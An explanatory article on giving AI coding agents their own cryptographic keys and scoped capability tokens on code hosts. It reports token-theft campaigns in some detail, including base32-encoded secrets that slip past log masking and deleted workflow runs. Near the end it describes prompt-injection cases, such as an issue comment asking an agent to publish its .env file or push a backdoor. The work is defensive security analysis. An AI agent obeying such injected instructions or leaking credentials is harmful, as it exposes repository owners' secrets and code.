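# Cryptographic identities and delegable permissions for AI agents on code-hosting platforms

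## How AI agents get access to code today

Code hosts, such as GitHub and GitLab, are services that store software projects and manage changes to them. AI agents now use these services alongside people. An agent is a program built around a large language model that takes a task and chooses its own steps, such as reading files, editing code, running tests and proposing the result. For most of those steps it needs a credential, which is data the host accepts as authorization for a request. Very often the credential belongs to a person, so the host treats the agent as that person. Several researchers have proposed instead giving each agent its own cryptographic key and narrow permissions, parts of which it can delegate to other agents.

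In a hypothetical team, Ana maintains acme/shop, the code repository for an online shop. She gives a bug report, issue 418, to a planning agent, which passes parts of the work to a coding agent and a testing agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorizing agents, begins with a similar example, in which a planning agent and its helper agents share a GitHub repository whose roles, such as reader and maintainer, suit people.

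### From issue 418 to a merged change

Most code hosts build on Git, a program that tracks changes in files. Dr. Eberle Zentrum defines a repository for beginners as a project folder with the complete history of its changes. An issue is a task, question or suggested improvement attached to a repository. Issue 418, for example, is a report that the checkout page applies a discount code twice.

The planning agent reads the issue and the code, and decides that the repair needs a change to the pricing function and a test that would have caught the fault. To change the pricing function, the coding agent copies the repository to the machine where it runs and creates a branch called `fix-418`, a parallel version it can edit without affecting `main`, the team's principal version. After editing the file, the agent makes a commit, which is a saved change with a short message, a time and an author's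 name. Git gives each commit a 40-character ID computed from its contents.

So far the new code exists only on the agent's machine. The agent pushes its commits, which means uploading them to the code host, and then opens a pull request. GitHub's glossary describes a pull request as a proposed change that collaborators accept or reject. Its page shows the changed lines and the discussion. A continuous integration service then builds and tests the code, as it does automatically after each new commit. The testing agent adds its test to `fix-418`, reads the results and reports a failure to the coding agent, which pushes another commit.

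In the meantime, `main` is a protected branch, which means a repository administrator has set conditions that the change must meet before it can be merged. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the available conditions, including a required number of approving reviews and a set of tests that must pass. Once the change meets the conditions set for `main`, someone with write access merges it, and Ana can close issue 418.

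By then the agents have sent the host dozens of requests to read the issue, copy the code, push changes, comment, and fetch test results. Each request arrives as a few lines of text, and one from a program can look exactly like one from a person.

### Authentication, authorization and attribution

For each request, the host has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide whether that party may do what it requests (authorization). The host may recognise the testing agent and still refuse to let it merge. Attribution is needed afterwards, perhaps months later, when the checkout page breaks again and somebody has to find out which agent made the change and for whom.

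*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, poses separate questions about identifying agents, authenticating them, authorizing them and auditing what they did. It asks for access systems that can distinguish agents from humans and names software development as a possible test case.

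Attribution is the hardest of these to pin down, because a log can show which agent acted and for whom without showing whether anyone checked the result carefully. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the documentation of four coding agents and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. For each step from assigned task to deployment, they recorded who may act, whose identity the action appears under, who must check it, who bears the consequences and what record remains. The providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no record described in the documentation that would show whether the user had done so.

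### One token, one name

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that agents reach resources through access controls designed for people and services. The most common such control on GitHub is the personal access token, a long string that GitHub accepts in place of a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the token is meant for access "on behalf of yourself" and allows everything its owner can do, except what the owner has turned off.

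Suppose Ana creates an access token and stores it in an environment variable, a named setting that programs started from her session can read. This is common practice, and GitHub (2026) recommends it in the instructions for its MCP server, a connector that gives AI agents access to repositories, issues and pull requests. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect tools to AI models. The connector can send the token with each request in a line that begins "Authorization: Bearer". Ana could instead sign in through her browser using a standard called OAuth. She would not have to copy a token herself, but the agent would still receive one for her account.

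A bearer token works for whoever holds it, and the host doesn't check how the holder got it. When a request arrives, the host looks up the token and identifies the user as Ana. All three agents have the same token, so the host identifies all three as Ana. If the planning agent calls the connector's tool for fetching the current user's profile, it gets Ana's.

The same lookup determines what the agent is allowed to do. GitHub's older "classic" tokens reach every repository their owner can reach, and they group permissions into large blocks called scopes. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, a setup page for the AI company's hosted agents, lists `repo` as the minimum scope both for opening a pull request and for reading issues in a private repository. If acme/shop is private, a planning agent that only needs to read issue 418 therefore receives a token that can also rewrite the code. The protection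 rules on `main` may not prevent this, because by default GitHub does not apply them to repository administrators, and Ana is one.

Ana can do better with a fine-grained token, which GitHub recommends. She can limit it to acme/shop and to a single permission, such as reading issues. She could also make a separate token for each agent, since GitHub allows her fifty. This fixes much of the authorization problem and is worth doing for anyone who keeps using personal tokens. But each permission applies to a whole repository, so a token that lets the coding agent write to `fix-418` also lets it write to other branches, unless branch protection prevents it. The planning agent can't use its own token to create a narrower one, so Ana has to do that on the settings page. The host also still attributes every agent's actions to Ana, whichever token the agent uses.

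An agent's commits can also carry the user's name, because Git takes a commit's author from a setting on the machine and does not check it. *Github Auth*, Nous Research's guide for an agent called Hermes, includes a step that enters the user's own name and email address in that setting.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London start-up where Manji was technical lead and no agent had its own GitHub identity. The team required every merge into `main` to have an approval from an account other than the author's. Over two weeks in October 2026, all 263 merges met this rule, not counting those by an automated updater. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision himself for some of these approvals and left it to the agent for others. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub recorded both kinds the same way.

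Outsiders can guess some of the missing information from the pull requests themselves. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, using 41 features of their commit messages, structure and code. It identified the right product with an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false identifications, of 97.2%. But if Ana's coding and testing agents run on the same product, the classifier has no evident way to tell them apart, and it cannot identify who sent either one.

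Static credentials are common beyond GitHub. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Code hosts have begun to offer alternatives. A GitHub App, for instance, is an integration that acts under its own identity with its own permissions. Anthropic offers one for its coding agent, and a repository administrator must install the app. In June 2026, GitHub let agents inside GitHub Actions, its automation service, run on that service's built-in token (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). GitHub (2026) made the same change for its command-line agent in July. By October, GitHub (2026) was previewing a way for agents to call its Copilot models as an organization's app, without a signed-in user.

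InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that agents in these workflows start with read-only access and that separate jobs do the writing, although a team can configure workflows to bypass both protections. With this setup, the agent no longer holds the person's key. But agents that run under one app share its name, so this setup alone does not give each agent its own identity.

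### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

To tell the agents apart, a platform needs each one to prove that it holds a secret without revealing the secret. Cryptography has made this possible for decades. One of its basic tools is the hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produce the same string, and changing even one comma produces a different string. Git's commit IDs are hashes, so an ID can identify one exact state of the code.

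A key pair consists of two linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key and can share the public key with anyone, since nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key. To sign a message, a program typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that they match. The check fails if someone alters the message or signs it with a different key.

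Public-key signatures let the host authenticate a caller without holding the caller's secret. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the host sends a random string, the agent's software signs it and the host checks the signature. An eavesdropper can't reuse the signature because the next string will be different. Passkeys, which many websites accept in place of passwords, use the same exchange. However, Ganesan notes that they require a human gesture at every use, so an agent working alone cannot use them.

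Code hosts already use signatures in places. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed its commits since April 2026, and they appear as "Verified" (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). The signature covers only the commit, so it is not evidence of who opened, approved or merged a pull request. Many developers also connect to GitHub by SSH, a protocol that authenticates them with a key pair. If an agent uses Ana's SSH key, its signatures are valid and the host identifies it as Ana, because a signature proves only that the signer controls the key.

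### Permissions kept in a list or carried in the hand

Once the host can identify each agent, it needs rules for what each may do. Here is one sensible way to divide the work on issue 418.

| | Ana | Planning agent | Coding agent | Testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 418 | read, write | read, comment | read | read |
| Branch `fix-418` | read, write | read | read, write | read, add tests |
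| Test results | read | read | read | read |
| Branch `main` | read, merge | read | read | read |

The host can store each row of this table with its resource, as an access list. The entry for `fix-418` then lists everyone who may touch the branch, and the host checks it whenever a request comes in. Alternatively, Ana can give each agent its own column of the table. The coding agent then holds an unforgeable statement that it may read and write `fix-418`, and presents it with its request. Such a statement is called a capability, an idea that *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces to the computer scientists Dennis and Van Horn.

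Access lists and capabilities can hold the same permissions, but they differ in what it takes to change them. If the coding agent wants a fourth agent to translate one error message, someone who controls the access lists must add the newcomer, whereas with capabilities the coding agent can issue a narrower capability derived from its own. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer capabilities for this reason, since they expect agents to be numerous and short-lived. However, capabilities are harder to revoke. Ana can quickly delete an entry from a list, but a capability already in circulation is hard to revoke unless the host checks whether it is still valid. *Overlaying Governance* takes a middle course, keeping the repository's existing roles and adding agents, sessions and delegation to them.

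Ana's classic personal access token does little more than identify her to the host, which then looks up what she may do. The token is therefore not a capability, even though the agent carries it. When the agent uses the token, the host consults only Ana's column of the table.

### The proposal

Each agent gets its own key pair, and the code host records the public key together with the agent's sponsor, the person or organisation answerable for it. Software acting for the agent signs every request with the private key and attaches a capability token, which specifies what the agent may do, to which resources and until when. The agent may pass on a narrower version of the token but never a wider one.

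Separate keys let the platform authenticate each agent individually, and the recorded sponsor lets it trace an agent's actions to a person. The agent's signature authenticates each request and leaves evidence of which key was used. Capability tokens handle authorization. They also help with attribution, because the grants form a chain from the testing agent through the planning agent back to Ana. Subramanian and Sengupta have proposed a design like this, as has Ganesan, who had not yet built a full implementation as of November 2026.

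For issue 418, the change would first affect the review. With the borrowed token, Ana counts as the author of the coding agent's pull request, so a rule like the one at Manji's company bars her from approving it, even if she is the first person to read the code. If the agent had its own identity, the acme team could either accept Ana's review as the required approval or bar whoever commissioned the work from approving it, as GitHub does for its own coding agent. The host can enforce either policy only if it can tell Ana from the agent.

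## What goes wrong when agents use a person's key

Before Ana can give her agents keys of their own, she has to find the ones they use now. Schneider writes in *Closing the AI agent identity governance gap* that most organizations issue an agent's credentials when they deploy it and never look at them again. In its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the security company GitGuardian says an organization should know which non-human identities exist, who owns them and what they can reach. On a code host, it also helps to know when each credential expires and whose name appears in the log when an agent uses it.

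GitHub's settings page lists the tokens Ana has created, but not the places where she has pasted them. Some of those places may have nothing to do with code. According to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 28% of incidents began entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents people build inside sales and project-tracking software often run on employees' credentials too.

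Two campaigns in the autumn of 2026 show what a thief can do with a single forgotten copy.

### The wfx-loot campaign

On November 10, 2026, an attacker began using stolen GitHub tokens to steal more credentials from the repositories those tokens could change. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after the attacker's labels for the malware ("wfx") and the stolen data ("loot"). According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, an analysis of more than 100 of the malicious commits, the tokens were valid and belonged to real developer and bot accounts. The attacker could therefore open pull requests and push commits as a developer would, without needing a flaw in GitHub.

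The target was GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows when code changes. A workflow often needs passwords or keys, for example to publish a package or update a website. The repository stores these as "secrets", and Actions supplies them when the workflow runs.

According to *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026), the attacker first opened a harmless-looking pull request, titled "docs: dependency audit notes", to confirm that the token could write to the repository. The attacker then added a script of about 1,500 lines to an existing workflow, attached it to the command that installs the project's packages, or put it in a new workflow on a throwaway branch. StepSecurity also found copies inside ordinary shell scripts that the project's automated jobs already ran.

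The script collected the Actions secrets, cloud and SSH credential files, command histories, and tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It used these to enter the victim's cloud accounts and set up further access. On Microsoft's Azure, for example, it added credentials that let the compromised repository's workflows sign in even after the owner had replaced every stolen token.

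The attacker then reverted the change and deleted the workflow run and its logs, usually within a minute. Often the only remaining trace was a gap in the run numbers, with run 213, for example, coming directly after run 211.

Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, which had opened these probing pull requests in 61,764 repositories, or about thirteen per account. In 10,431 of these cases, the account's owner had access to the repository only as a collaborator or a member of an organization. Bailey (2026), in *wfx-loot*, reports that the stealer ran in at least 1,835 repositories. That is about 3% of those probed, partly because the attacker pushed the script only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it to run. The true number may be higher, because the script had settings for private repositories and outside researchers cannot see those repositories.

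When Aikido counted the probing pull requests, 92% were still open. Many may be in repositories that nobody looks at any more. But one would also be easy to miss in a busy repository like acme/shop. Ana's agents already open pull requests there under her name, and another about documentation would look like their work.

### The Gheist campaign

*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a secret-stealing campaign that Wiz, a cloud security company, had been tracking since September 15. The attackers' tool went through every repository a stolen token could reach. In each one, it created a branch named `ci-sync-` plus six random characters and added a workflow that printed the repository's secrets to the workflow's log.

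GitHub hides secrets in logs, but only where they appear exactly as stored. The workflow printed them in base32, a different way of writing the same data, so GitHub's filter missed them. The tool downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. The secrets left through GitHub's own API, so a company had no suspicious outside server to block.

By late October, Wiz had recovered more than 13,500 of these branches from more than 850 compromised accounts. Most of the danger was in private repositories, because since July GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run themselves, where the researchers found completed runs. The Hacker News' *Gheist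 Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026) points out that Wiz does not give the number of organizations whose secrets leaked, so the branch and account totals do not show how many thefts succeeded.

In some companies, the tool switched between the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes. Hours later, somebody used cloud credentials from the same company to list the secrets it kept in Amazon's secrets store. The timing suggests a connection, but *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Wiz does not say how anyone obtained those credentials.

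### Where the stolen tokens came from

None of these analyses traces a stolen token to an AI agent. For Gheist, the sources McCarthy and Ramati could identify were infostealers (malicious programs that collect saved passwords and keys) and earlier attacks on widely used software, such as the security scanner Trivy. For wfx-loot, StepSecurity found that GitHub had issued some of the tokens to an app run by the hosting company Fly.io. StepSecurity had not established how the attacker got them and had no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. Most of the campaign used other credentials, such as personal access tokens.

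Related cases also involve ordinary leaks. After Megalodon, a similar campaign in May 2026, the security company Hudson Rock compared the usernames linked to the affected repositories with its records of infected computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 331 of the 978 names matched. At least 57 of the accounts in Gheist's first phase had also been victims of Megalodon. Datadog Security Labs tracked campaigns that used tokens leaked when their owners posted them by mistake or had their computers compromised.

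Both wfx-loot and Gheist show the danger of bearer tokens in general, but they are not evidence that agents leak tokens more often than people do.

Each agent that borrows a person's key creates another copy to protect. Okta's *Threat Research* warns that the credentials AI tools use are typically long-lived and occasionally sit in text files on a developer's computer, where an infostealer can collect them. The agent itself may also have flaws. SecurityWeek's *Application Security* page lists a vulnerability in OpenAI's Codex that attackers could have used to compromise GitHub tokens, though it is not a known case of theft.

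On October 19, one version of the Gheist tool began searching the machines that some companies use to run their own workflows. It looked for 31 kinds of token in home directories, shell histories and `.env` files, where developers keep settings for their programs. It also read the environment variables of every running process, where Ana keeps the token for her agents. Anyone starting an inventory can use the attackers' search list as a decent checklist.

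### Old tokens and unused permissions

A stolen token is more useful to an attacker the longer it works and the more it allows. BlueFlag Security measured both for its report *The State of Developer Risk 2026*, which Pogorelec (2026) summarizes in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*. In the report's data, 99% of repository access tokens had no expiry date, 84% allowed changes to code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them.

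People also had more access than they used. The average developer had not used 61% of their permissions. In four out of five organizations, some developer accounts still had administrator rights after more than 90 days of inactivity.

Agents also had excess permissions. BlueFlag found that 68% of the developer and service accounts that agents worked under had administrator permissions. In six out of ten organizations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository. Unapproved agents were present in 83% of the organizations, most of which had no list of approved tools.

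These figures come from BlueFlag's pooled data on the organizations it measured. How well they describe other organizations depends on how many were in the pool and how BlueFlag chose them. BlueFlag also sells a product for managing the risks it measured, which covers developers, service accounts and AI coding agents, according to its reseller's announcement, Knovation Solutions' *AI is changing software development. But who is governing the AI?* (2026).

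Some of the numbers need careful reading too. BlueFlag reports eight non-human identities for every human developer, but it counts each access token as an identity, so a developer with eight forgotten tokens would produce that ratio without any bots. An unused permission also isn't always unnecessary, since a maintainer may need the right to restore a deleted branch only once a year.

Oso, which sells tools for managing agents' permissions, worked with Cyera Research on a larger study of 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. This study also comes from a vendor and covers workplace permissions in general, so it can't confirm BlueFlag's percentages for code, but it supports the basic finding that people hold far more access than they use.

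### What separate agent keys would change

The harms described so far fall into four kinds: theft of the credential, access beyond what the task needs, loss of attribution, and the inability to revoke one agent's access alone. Giving each agent its own key pair would affect these harms very differently.

Signing requests reduces the risk from theft, because a signed request that leaks into a log is much less useful to a thief than a leaked bearer token. But the team still has to store the private key somewhere. The wfx-loot script collected SSH credential files, and Gheist's search covered private keys, so an infostealer could take an agent's key from an ordinary file just as it takes a token. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well the team guards the key.

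Agent keys would not protect the other secrets in a repository either. If the workflow that publishes Ana's shop uses a cloud password, anyone who reads that password can still use it.

Giving an agent its own key does not by itself limit what the agent can do. If Ana created an identity for her testing agent and made it an administrator, the agent could do as much damage as before. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that an agent with a developer's full permissions can install packages, push branches and change the configuration of automated jobs. Compromising the agent is then as serious as compromising the developer's computer. A separate identity lets Ana give the agent narrower permissions, but she still has to choose them, and an agent can also misuse access that it validly holds.

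Choosing an agent's permissions is difficult because write access can expose more than the branch the agent is working on. The coding agent needs to write to `fix-418`, but anyone with write access to a repository can read every secret configured in it, according to GitHub documentation cited by The Hacker News. Gheist relied on this access. A stolen token only had to be used to create a branch and add a workflow, so protecting `main` would not have stopped the attack. Branch protection can also be bypassed, as the wfx-loot script did by forging passing test results.

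**Separate keys would fix lost attribution between Ana and her agents.** If a thief used Ana's token, the work would appear under her name, just as Gheist's commits appeared under the names of the tokens' owners. With separate keys, nobody would have to guess whether Ana or the coding agent pushed a commit. A thief with the coding agent's private key would still appear in the log as the coding agent, but Ana would know which key to investigate and that she had not made the change herself.

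The host also has to show people what it records. For 173 of the wfx-loot pull requests, opened from 19 accounts, GitHub recorded the Fly.io app as the program that had made the request. StepSecurity found this in the field `performed_via_github_app`, which programs can read. The pull requests themselves still showed the account's owner as the author, so anyone who looked only at the author would have blamed the wrong party.

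If the testing agent starts behaving strangely, Ana can revoke its token, but this also stops the planning and coding agents, which use the same token, and any of her own scripts that depend on it. With separate keys, she could disable only the testing agent. She could get most of this benefit today by making a separate token for each agent.

Separate tokens would not help if GitHub had to act against the account itself. About two-thirds of the accounts in the Gheist campaign were no longer available on GitHub by October 24. McCarthy and Ramati think this was probably a response to the attack, since they had reported it to GitHub. When an agent works through Ana's account, suspending that account also locks her out. If the agent had its own identity, GitHub could suspend the agent and leave her account alone. Cutting off access would not undo what an intruder had already planted, such as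 the extra Azure credentials, and how quickly it takes effect depends on the platform.

### An inventory for Ana's three agents

Ana starts with GitHub's list of her tokens and then searches the machines and services where her agents run. She finds the same classic token in three places. The planning agent reads it from an environment variable on her laptop, and the coding agent reads it from a `.env` file on the machine where it works. The testing agent runs in GitHub Actions, so she had saved a copy there as a repository secret. GitHub shows her the names of repository secrets but not their contents, so she had forgotten what this one held.

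| | Planning agent | Coding agent | Testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Ana's classic token | Ana's classic token | Ana's classic token |
| Where the copy is | Environment variable on Ana's laptop | `.env` file on the agent's machine | Repository secret in acme/shop |
| What it can reach | Read and write in every repository Ana can change | Read and write in every repository Ana can change | Read and write in every repository Ana can change |
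| What the task needs | Read the code, comment on issue 418 | Read issue 418, write to `fix-418` | Add tests to `fix-418`, read test results |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |
| Name in the host's log | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Person answerable | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| What else stops if Ana revokes it | Coding and testing agents | Planning and testing agents | Planning and coding agents |

The testing agent's copy of Ana's token is the most urgent to deal with. Anyone who can write to acme/shop can read its secrets, so a thief who stole a colleague's token could also read Ana's and use it to change every other repository she has write access to. Ana should revoke the token, not just delete the secret, because someone may already have read it. Until her agents have their own keys, she should give each one a separate fine-grained token with an expiry date.

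## Creating an identity for each agent and guarding its key

Ana's inventory lists three agents because she set up three programs to do three jobs. But all three may run on the same company's model, and on a busy day the coding agent may run as several copies, each working on a different issue. Before she creates any keys, she has to decide whether to assign them by model, by program or by running copy.

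### What counts as one agent

A hypothetical larger team has 20 configured agents, each with its own instructions, tools and job. Between them, the agents use two models and three commercial products, and up to four copies of each agent run at once. The team has 500 tasks a day, and each task goes to a single agent.

| One identity for each | Identities | What the log can show | How finely permissions can differ |
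|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | Which model acted | By model |
| Product | 3 | Which company's software acted | By product |
| Configured agent | 20 | Which agent acted, but not which copy | By job |
| Running copy | Up to 80 at a time | Which copy acted | By copy, though copies usually need the same access |
| Task | 500 new ones a day, or 182,500 a year | Which task the action belonged to | By task |

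An identity for each model or product is too coarse. If Ana's coding and testing agents ran on the same product, they would share one name and one set of permissions. An identity for each task allows the narrowest permissions, but it splits an agent's history across many identities. Anyone checking how often the coding agent had broken the checkout page would have to combine records from hundreds of names.

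Microsoft recommends one identity per "logical agent" in the planning guide for Entra Agent ID, its agent identity service. A logical agent is roughly the configured agent in the table, and extra copies of the same code do not need their own identities. For agents that work in sequence and have different responsibilities, as Ana's do, Microsoft suggests one identity per role, so each can have its own permissions and log entries. This is a good default for a code host, which can record the task number separately.

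A configured agent can change while its name stays the same, as when Ana moves the coding agent to a new model. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), a draft standard for naming running programs, allows a name to include a hash of the program's code. The log then identifies the exact version, but every update creates a new name, and permissions must be granted again. Recording the version next to a stable name is easier. In either case, a hash of the agent's code would not reveal that a vendor had changed the model behind it.

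The team will also have many more keys than identities. Some systems make a new key pair for every credential, so if credentials last an hour, 20 agents running around the clock use 480 key pairs a day. Software creates and discards these, so people only have to maintain the 20 agents' identities, permissions and sponsors.

Even 20 credentials can be too many if each one requires a form and an administrator. Carleton, an Anthropic employee, observes in the exploratory draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) that the person who creates an agent usually isn't authorized to issue credentials for the services it will use. In practice, nobody issues separate credentials, and all the agents in an installation share one.

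### Three kinds of identifier

The simplest name for an agent is its own public key. The did:key method uses such names as decentralised identifiers (DIDs), whose holders can prove control of them without a central registry. Its specification, from the CCG, a community group at the web standards body W3C, defines the name as the public key plus a code for the key type, written as letters and digits. With Ed25519, a common signature scheme, the name begins `did:key:z6Mk`. To verify the agent, the host decodes the public key from the name and uses it to check the agent's signature. The host doesn't have to look anything up, but the name contains nothing about Ana, so the host needs a separate record that she is responsible for the agent.

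Alternatively, the code host can create an account for the agent, store its public key, sponsor and permissions there, and check each signed request against that record. But other services have little reason to rely on the account unless they trust the host.

The third option is a workload identity, which an issuer gives to a running program based on where and how it runs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used system for this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, is developing a more general version called WIMSE. According to Rosomakho and Salowey (2025), every SPIFFE name is a valid WIMSE name, but not the reverse.

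The coding agent's name might be `spiffe://acme.example/agents/coding`. Here, `acme.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems under one set of security rules. The issuer for that domain signs a credential linking the name to the agent's public key. The host checks the issuer's signature, then uses the public key in the credential to check the agent's signature.

The host needs the issuer's genuine public key for the first check. The IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2024) requires a secure way to obtain it but leaves the method open. Rosomakho and Salowey forbid services to treat a name as authenticated without a credential. They also advise against accepting all names that share a prefix unless a policy explicitly calls for it. If Ana gave write access to everything under `spiffe://acme.example/agents/`, any agent that acme later added there would also have write access.

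### What happens when the key changes

Suppose Ana replaces the coding agent's key because she thinks somebody has copied it. With did:key, the new key produces a new name, so she has to update every permission that uses the old one, and the agent's history is split between the two names. The old name stays valid because did:key has no way to deactivate it, so the host has to block it separately. For these reasons, the W3C CCG strongly discourages using did:key for interactions that last weeks or months. It recommends longer use only where the team is highly confident that hardware isolates the private key. did:key is much better suited to an identity that exists for one task.

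If the agent has an account on the code host, Ana stores the new public key there and everything else stays the same. The host should keep the old public key so it can still check old signatures. If the agent has a workload identity, the issuer signs a new credential for the same name, which it may already do several times a day.

Reusing a stable name creates a different risk. If Ana retires the testing agent and later gives its name to another program, the new program may inherit forgotten permissions, and the log will list both programs' actions under the same name. Rosomakho and Salowey therefore advise against reassigning names. Carleton's draft forbids it and requires that the identifier stay the same when someone renames the agent.

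### Decentralised identifiers or workload identities

Subramanian and Sengupta favour DIDs because they doubt that any central body could manage identities for all the short-lived agents they expect. A comment by astral100 (2026) on the NIST draft adds portability as a reason to use them. The comment's primary author is an AI agent with a DID on the AT Protocol, the open network behind the social platform Bluesky, where an agent can move to another provider and keep its name. These DIDs are of the did:plc type, which uses a public directory and separate rotation keys, so the agent can also change its signing key without losing its name.

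*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group has since adopted, treats an agent as a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools. Companies already have ways to identify programs, and the draft applies them to agents, giving each exactly one WIMSE identifier. The main worry is that new schemes built in isolation will duplicate existing ones and be incompatible with each other. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the people behind the draft, argues that the necessary standards already exist and only need to be put together.

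The case for DIDs is somewhat weaker on a code host, because the host is already a central party that knows Ana and stores her repository. Subramanian and Sengupta also acknowledge that their own approach still requires some central trust, since a DID directory has to be trustworthy and domain names depend on registrars. For acme's own agents, a workload identity or an account on the host is the easier choice.

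Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) make more sense for outside contributors. A volunteer who runs an agent on a home server and contributes to projects on several code-hosting platforms has no company to issue workload identities. A platform could accept both DIDs and workload identities.

Carleton's draft shows how far the workload approach can reduce administrative work. An administrator approves an agent platform's issuer once, and the service then accepts agents it has never seen before. But the platform signs on the agents' behalf, and individual agents have no keys of their own. An agent still presents a bearer credential, and the draft leaves proof of possession as an open question.

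### Enrolling an agent

Enrolment ties a new key to the agent's name. A small signing program on the coding agent's machine generates a key pair and keeps the private key. It then sends the public key to an issuer, run by acme or the code host, and requests a credential in the agent's name.

Anyone could send such a request, so the issuer needs evidence that it comes from the right program. Kasselman and colleagues call this check a posture assessment. The issuer might examine a hash of the software, a statement from the machine's security hardware or the platform's record of where the program is running. For the testing agent, it could require evidence that the job belongs to acme/shop's own workflows. The planning agent runs on Ana's laptop, where the issuer may have little evidence beyond her own assertion. The draft accepts an operator's assertion as one possible signal, but says that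 higher-risk deployments may need several independent signals. None of these checks can detect that the agent has just read an issue containing hostile instructions.

The issuer also records Ana as the agent's sponsor. Microsoft Entra requires at least one sponsor when someone creates an agent identity. The sponsor decides whether the organization still needs the agent and can disable it, but can't change its credentials. The owner, a technical administrator, does that, though Entra doesn't require an agent to have one. A sponsor can be a group, which helps when someone leaves the company. But Entra allows up to 100 sponsors per agent, and with that many it may be hard to find one who feels responsible for it.

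Finally, the issuer signs the credential. Kasselman and colleagues require an expiry time and recommend a short lifetime. The signing program requests a new credential before the old one expires, and the issuer can repeat its checks. The issuer can refuse the request if the machine no longer passes, or if Ana has left acme and nobody has replaced her as sponsor.

The draft treats fixed API keys as an antipattern because they are usually long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to any identity. If an older system can't accept the new credential, the agent may exchange it for one that the system supports.

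### Keeping the private key away from the model

Whatever a language model reads can end up in what it writes. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions where an agent will read them, in the hope that it will follow them. A comment on issue 418 might ask the coding agent to paste its `.env` file into the pull request "for debugging". If the private key were in that file, the agent could publish it.

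Leaving the key out of the prompt isn't enough. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of its Agentic Workflows, notes that a prompt-injected agent with a command line can search for secrets in configuration files, SSH keys, data about running processes and workflow logs. It can then upload them or hide them in a public comment. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials or those its tools need. In practice, the signing program has to run somewhere the agent's commands can't reach, such as a separate container or another machine.

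GitHub's design puts the agent in one container and the credentials for its tools in another, behind a gateway. A separate proxy holds the token for the language model and forwards the agent's calls to the model. The agent still needs compilers and other software from the host machine, so GitHub gives it a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This trades some safety for convenience, and it depends on covering the right folders.

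Subramanian and Sengupta propose a similar separation, in which a "credential wallet" runs as its own process and accepts only messages of fixed types. To push a commit to `fix-418`, the coding agent would send the wallet a request. The wallet would check the request against its rules, sign it, send it straight to the host and tell the agent only whether the push had worked. The signed material would never pass through the model's context. Subramanian and Sengupta also recommend that the wallet word every refusal identically so that an attacker can't work out the rules by trial and error, although this means an honest agent gets no explanation either.

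Separation also matters when many agents depend on the same credentials. In Entra, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials for all the agent identities created from it, so a thief who compromises the blueprint can affect them all. Microsoft recommends one blueprint for each set of agents that share a runtime, secrets, files and a network. Under that recommendation, Ana needs three blueprints because her agents run on her laptop, on a separate machine and in GitHub Actions.

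### What an injected agent can still get signed

A wallet prevents an attacker from taking the key, but if it signs any text the agent sends, an attacker who controls the agent can do almost as much as one who has the key. The wallet is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The wallet should instead accept only a few specific requests, such as "push this commit to `fix-418`", and construct the signed message itself.

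A prompt-injected coding agent could still ask the wallet to push a commit containing a back door. The request would pass with a valid signature because the agent is allowed to push to `fix-418`, and the wallet can check the branch but can't tell whether the code is malicious.

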